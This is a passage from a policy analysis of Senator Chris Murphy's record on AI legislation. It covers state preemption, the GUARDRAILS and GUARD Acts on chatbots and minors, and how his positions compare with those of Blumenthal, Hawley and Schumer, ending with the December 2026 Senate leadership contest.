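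The order has not stopped states from legislating. Six months after Trump signed it, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, the successor to SB 2, on May 1, 2026, and this time Lamont signed. The law requires chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to respond with appropriate resources, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont. It also requires disclosure when AI is used in hiring and employment decisions. The chatbot rule is close to the one Murphy had described in his video six months earlier. The House's ban would have prevented Connecticut from enforcing that rule until 2035.

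There is no known statement by Murphy on the December 2025 order. Markey introduced a bill that month to deny the order funding, and Murphy was not among the ten cosponsors Axios named. Murphy joined a separate bill that Brian Schatz was already working on.

Schatz introduced the *GUARDRAILS Act* on March 26, 2026, with Murphy and four other Democrats as original cosponsors. It is unrelated to the GUARD Act, which concerns AI companions. Apart from its title, the bill has one section, which would cancel Trump's order and bar the use of federal money to carry it out. The bill would give states no new powers and would not prevent Congress from overriding their laws later.

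The bill is unlikely to pass. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter's *S. 4216* (2026) showed no further action as of June. It has no Republican cosponsors in the Senate, Trump could veto it, and it will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Don Beyer of Virginia leads a companion bill in the House.

### One rulebook or fifty

When Trump announced his order, he said there must be "only One Rulebook" if America was to keep its lead in AI (quoted in the National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?*, 2025). A good argument for this is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and cannot easily build a separate version for Connecticut. If Colorado requires care against discrimination, California wants training data disclosed and Utah wants chatbots to identify themselves, the company has to satisfy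 all three. Google can afford the lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, conceded that preemption would "in principle" make rules more consistent and compliance simpler.

There is also a democratic argument for preemption. A company may find it cheapest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state is California, its legislators decide what people in Connecticut can use, though nobody in Connecticut elected them. Congress represents both states, and its power over interstate commerce plainly allows it to set a single national rule.

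Opponents of the moratorium usually reply that Congress has this power and does not use it. Just before the 99–1 vote, Blackburn said on the Senate floor that Congress had shown that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws to protect children and performers. The moratorium would have suspended those laws without putting any general federal rules in their place. The pause, as its supporters called it, might also have made a federal law less likely, because companies that no longer had to worry about state laws would have had less reason to accept federal ones.

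The patchwork of state laws is also less chaotic than its critics suggest. Most bills die, as Connecticut's did two years in a row, so the number in the title of "1,000 AI Bills", an article by preemption advocates Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, is larger than the number that become law. States also copy one another. Cantwell listed 17 states, including Texas and Tennessee as well as California, that let people opt out of profiling. Differences in wording still cost companies money, but that is a better argument for a good federal law than for a ban on state ones.

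Murphy's support for federal rules is consistent with his defense of state ones, because Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. He had also called the Trump administration "fully captured" by the industry, a belief that would give him good reason to oppose making it the only regulator.

But state laws are a weak answer to Murphy's largest fear, the loss of millions of jobs. He listed that danger first in his office's release on the GUARDRAILS Act, where he argued that states need the power to shield families from AI. Connecticut can require disclosure when AI is used in hiring, but it can do very little to stop a national company from automating its offices. His argument about China doesn't support his case for state laws either, because China's rules are national and are almost no evidence of how fifty separate sets of rules would work.

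It is unclear whether Murphy would give up state laws in exchange for a strong federal one. He did not address this in the remarks that WSHU reported or in his statement on the GUARDRAILS Act. In the same press release, Schatz said that Congress had a responsibility to get AI right and that states must not be penalized for acting "in the meantime", which suggests he sees their role as at least partly temporary. Murphy set no such limit, but one line in a press release is weak evidence of a settled view.

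Members of both parties have since drafted versions of that trade. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that went further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and also override state AI laws.

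That is much more than the moratorium offered, and more than the watermarks and chatbot limits Murphy had proposed in Munich. It could also override the chatbot rules Connecticut had just passed, depending on how broadly Congress wrote it. A senator who voted against the moratorium could still accept this bargain in good conscience, because this time the states would get federal protection in return.

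## Bills he cosponsored, and how he compares with Blumenthal, Hawley and Schumer

The only bill specifically about AI that Murphy cosponsored in 2025 was the GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on October 28. Its other first cosponsors were Blumenthal, Mark Warner, Mark Kelly and the Republican Katie Britt. Parents who blamed chatbots for a child's suicide or self-harm attended the launch, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Six weeks earlier, several such parents had testified before a subcommittee that Hawley chairs. One was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of talking with a character on the app Character.AI.

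### The GUARD Act

The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) would have required companies to keep everyone under 18 from using AI companions. It defined these broadly, as chatbots that give human-like responses and whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. To identify minors, companies would have had to require every user of any general chatbot to open an account and prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Entering a birth date would not have been enough, and existing accounts would have been frozen until their owners passed the check.

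Some of the duties would also have applied to chatbots' conversations with adults. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, every chatbot would have had to disclose that it was not human. No chatbot could have posed as a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

The bill also included two new federal crimes, both punishable by fines of up to $100,000 per offense but not by prison. The first applied to companies that offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might draw minors into sexual conduct. The second covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence.

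In *Murphy, Blumenthal, Hawley, Britt Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots*, Senator Chris Murphy's office quotes him giving two reasons for the bill. He said that AI companions make teenagers "more isolated and disconnected", and that some chatbots have encouraged young people to hurt themselves or others. His colleagues also gave the second reason, which he called "even scarier", but isolation was Murphy's own theme. The two reasons support different laws. A company can try to train a chatbot not to encourage suicide, and a court can punish the company if it fails, but only a ban would deal with isolation as Murphy understands it.

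He also said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". That figure is almost certainly too high. In a survey that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published in July 2025, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Hawley's claim that more than 70 percent of American children "are now using" these products was closer, but he too treated having tried one as using it.

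The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the bill a "sprawling surveillance and censorship regime". Its best point was that a company cannot identify children without checking adults too. A 40-year-old who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have had to hand over proof of age, and people who ask chatbots about their health or their marriage have good reasons to stay anonymous. The bill required companies to collect as little data as they could, encrypt it and never sell it, but a company that complied could still lose the data to hackers. EFF went too far in saying that the bill would prohibit minors from using "AI tools". The bill barred minors from AI companions, although the definition was loose enough that a cautious company might have shut them out of much more.

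The free speech objection is harder to settle. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography sites, but states could already keep pornography from minors. The Court held in 2011 that states cannot ban the sale of violent video games to minors, and a companion that plays a fictional character is more like a game than pornography. Supporters of a ban can reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. When Character.AI's maker asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit on free speech grounds, the judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

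Other critics worry about what children would lose. Ambrose (2026) argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans were ineffective when legislators tried them on social media. She was writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund. She preferred parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep the tools that help them. But parental controls work best for children whose parents are already paying attention. Still, Ambrose is right that the original bill took little account of benefits. Its definition included "therapeutic communication," so it would have kept a 17-year-old from using a carefully tested counseling program as well as a chatbot playing a flirtatious cartoon character.

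The day after the launch, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, which weakened the claim that a ban was unworkable.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Murphy is not on the committee and had no vote. The committee rewrote the bill before approving it, and the amended version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act* (2026), addresses some of the critics' objections. Only users of AI companions would need an account and an age check, and a company could rely on age information that an app store or bank had already verified. The committee dropped the 30-minute reminders and the reference to therapy. It narrowed the crime concerning suicide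 and violence to cover only chatbots that push minors toward them, and raised the maximum fines to $250,000. It also added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it, which suggests that the members expected a constitutional challenge.

A companion is now a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and that also shows lasting affection, takes part in "emotional disclosures from the user", or keeps up a persona as a character or sentient being. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets would probably be unaffected. A general chatbot that a teenager confides in every night might still count, and the company would have to guess how a court would rule.

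By May the bill had 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans, and was on the Senate calendar. There is no record of a floor vote since, and the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Another Senate committee later advanced four competing bills on children's online safety, some of which dealt with chatbots, and the House had passed its own competing package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

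The rewrite did not change one provision of the GUARD Act, which would leave in force any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the federal one. On chatbots, at least, Murphy cosponsored a bill that would set a national minimum and let Connecticut go further.

### His other bills of 2025

The Congressional Record's index of Murphy's activity in 2025, GovInfo's *MURPHY, CHRISTOPHER (a Senator from Connecticut)*, runs to well over a hundred measures, and only the GUARD Act's entry mentions AI. Three others that he cosponsored deal with algorithms or with the design of online platforms:

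- **S. 278**, led by Brian Schatz, is a successor to the 2023 social media bill. It drops the parental consent rule and would ban personalized recommendations for anyone under 17.
- **S. 232**, led by Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Landlords who feed their rents into the same software, for example, can end up raising prices together without ever meeting.
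- **S. 1748**, led by Marsha Blackburn with Blumenthal as the main Democrat, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not harm minors. Murphy joined it in July.

Two more, on app-based work (S. 2488) and on companies' use of personal data (S. 3570), might affect some AI products in practice.

None of the 16 bills Murphy introduced that year was about AI. They covered subjects such as noncompete agreements, background checks for gun buyers and the rights of college athletes. The index also lists no remarks by him about AI on the Senate floor. He warned that year that AI would destroy the economy and the culture, but he did so in essays, interviews and speeches elsewhere.

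This is less damning than it sounds, because Murphy sat on neither Commerce nor Judiciary, and a senator in the minority can introduce any bill he likes and still not get a hearing. But it means that nobody can look up what he thinks a federal AI law should contain, as they can for Blumenthal and Hawley.

### Blumenthal and Hawley: licenses, tests and layoffs

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies would need a license from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, and the body could audit license holders. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their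 users post. The framework also called for export controls against China, disclosure of training data, watermarks on deepfakes and strict limits on generative AI for children.

Licensing is open to the charge of regulatory capture, especially because Altman had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency. The senators' best answer is that requiring licenses only for the most sophisticated models would exempt small companies, though this would hold only until small companies can build such models.

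Murphy could not have cosponsored the framework because it is not a bill, and there is no known statement by him on it. His "very easy steps" of February 2026, watermarks and keeping children from chatbots, resemble the framework's last and least disputed items but do not include its license requirement.

Two years later the pair turned part of the framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems, which the bill defines by the computing power used in training, would have to take part before releasing a model or pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for risks such as loss of control and use by hostile powers. The department would also draw up options for permanent oversight, including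 possible nationalization. The computing threshold is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and the bill would miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

This bill addresses Murphy's complaint that executives had built machines "they could not understand or control" more directly than anything he signed. The 2025 index lists neither this bill nor the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108, under his name. Hawley introduced the second bill with Warner that November. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled. The Labor Department would publish the results.

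The jobs bill might help settle whether AI is already eliminating jobs, though it would not save any. Companies could inflate its figures by blaming AI for unrelated layoffs ("AI-washing"), or lower them by keeping quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Still, the bill is modest and inexpensive, and it addresses the danger Murphy talks about most. His not cosponsoring it is weak evidence that he opposes it, since he may not have been asked.

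### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Schumer had more power over AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 than the other three senators because, as majority leader, he decided what came to the floor. In June 2023 he presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, which listed aims (security, accountability, protecting democratic foundations, and explainable systems) but no rules. He said innovation "must be our North Star".

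Schumer then held nine "Insight Forums" for senators between September and December. The first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked who thought government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. He kept out the press and the public because he thought people would speak more frankly without cameras. Hawley refused to attend and complained that the Senate was inviting monopolists to advise it in private. Elizabeth Warren also objected to the secrecy.

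In May 2024, Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young published a roadmap based on the forums. It called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, but on most other subjects it encouraged committees to consider legislation. The AI Now Institute and allied groups replied with a "shadow report" arguing that a year of meetings had produced a plan that would subsidize the industry and do very little to restrain it.

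The critics were right about the result, since Congress ended 2024 without a general AI law. Schumer's defense is that Republicans held the House, so any law needed their agreement, and that most senators had started out knowing very little about AI. That is a better excuse for the lack of a law than for the lack of a Senate vote, because he could have brought a licensing or liability bill to the floor and made his colleagues take a position. Murphy did not help write the roadmap and is not known to have endorsed or attacked it.

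### Four positions

All four senators voted to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, so the last column of this table uses other evidence where available.

| | Harm he puts first | Instrument | The companies | China | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Murphy** | Lost jobs and lost human connection | Federal rules, mostly unspecified; companion ban for minors | Driven only by profit | Rules will not lose the race | Cosponsored the GUARDRAILS Act; national minimum on chatbots |
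| **Blumenthal** | Harm to consumers and children; loss of control | Licenses, testing, lawsuits | Cannot police themselves | Export controls | National minimum on chatbots |
| **Hawley** | Harm to workers and children | Testing, lawsuits, layoff reports, companion ban for minors | Monopolists | Cut AI ties | Publicly fought the moratorium; national minimum on chatbots |
| **Schumer** | Falling behind, alongside security and job risks | Research money; bills from committees | Partners to consult | Outcompete it | Little beyond his vote |

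Blumenthal and Hawley favor investigations and lawsuits partly because they used to bring them as state attorneys general, Blumenthal in Connecticut for 20 years and Hawley briefly in Missouri. The GUARD Act lets state attorneys general sue too. Schumer is cautious because, as leader, he has to hold together a party that includes both supporters and opponents of the industry. Murphy treats AI mostly as a question about how people ought to live, which may be why he has explained the danger much more clearly than what he would do about it.

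Murphy and Hawley also agree on this point. They disagree about guns, abortion, taxes and Trump, and Murphy opposed the 2025 tax law that Hawley voted for, but both doubt that a product is good for people just because they choose it. Hawley, a religious conservative, thinks that work and family give life meaning and that large technology companies erode both. Murphy reached a similar view through his work on loneliness. Both men see a chatbot that replaces a friend and a program that replaces a job as the same kind of loss, even if the customer is satisfied and the economy grows. Someone in either party who thinks markets mostly give people what they want will find this argument paternalistic.

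The agreement is strongest on measures that need no taxes and offend no large group of voters, such as a ban on AI companions for minors. If AI eliminated millions of jobs, Congress would have to decide who pays the people who lost them, and the old divisions would probably return. In 2025 Murphy cosponsored bills to strengthen unions and raise the minimum wage, which few Republicans support.

Murphy and Hawley also disagree sharply on China. Hawley's S. 321 would prohibit American developers from advancing AI capabilities in China, while Murphy argues that Americans have exaggerated the race with China as a reason to avoid rules. Hawley can favor strict rules at home and still want to win the race because he would rely on cutting China off from American AI development.

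### The new majority

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, with at least 55 seats in the Congress that begins in January. On November 12, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader. He made AI part of his case, saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with how fast the risks were arriving.

*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's plan, which called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and for making developers liable for the harm they cause. That is close to what Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Van Hollen also wanted a joint committee of Congress on AI, a ban on AI systems improving themselves in ways that could let them escape human control, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of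 expert advisers that Congress closed in 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer replied that the senator had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation" and would be ready to start in January.

Schumer beat Van Hollen for Democratic leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the secret ballot. One can infer little about AI from the result. The two men agree on most issues, as MPR News reported in *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), and they argued mainly over whether the party needed a new leader after ten years.

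Murphy never publicly chose between Schumer and Van Hollen. In November 2025, after eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with Republicans to end a government shutdown, he called for "more effective leadership", according to Fox News' *Democratic leadership member Sen. Chris Murphy urges ‘more effective leadership’ from Schumer*. The following March he would not say whether he would vote to keep Schumer, as WSHU reported in *Murphy won’t say if Schumer should remain Senate minority leader* (2026). Asked again on *Meet the Press*, he said that Senate Democrats were united. Stevenson still counted him as uncommitted in mid-November, in *Full List of Senators Backing Chris Van Hollen Over Chuck Schumer*. Blumenthal backed Schumer, while Murphy missed the vote, according to Hagen (2026), in *Blumenthal backs Schumer for majority leader; Murphy misses vote*. Murphy is also not known to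 have commented on Van Hollen's AI plan.

The majority gives Democrats control of the committees and the calendar. Cantwell, still the top Democrat on Commerce, had already published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks that autumn, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Democrats will need at least four or five Republicans to pass any AI law, and Hawley is one of the few who have already put their names to strict AI bills.
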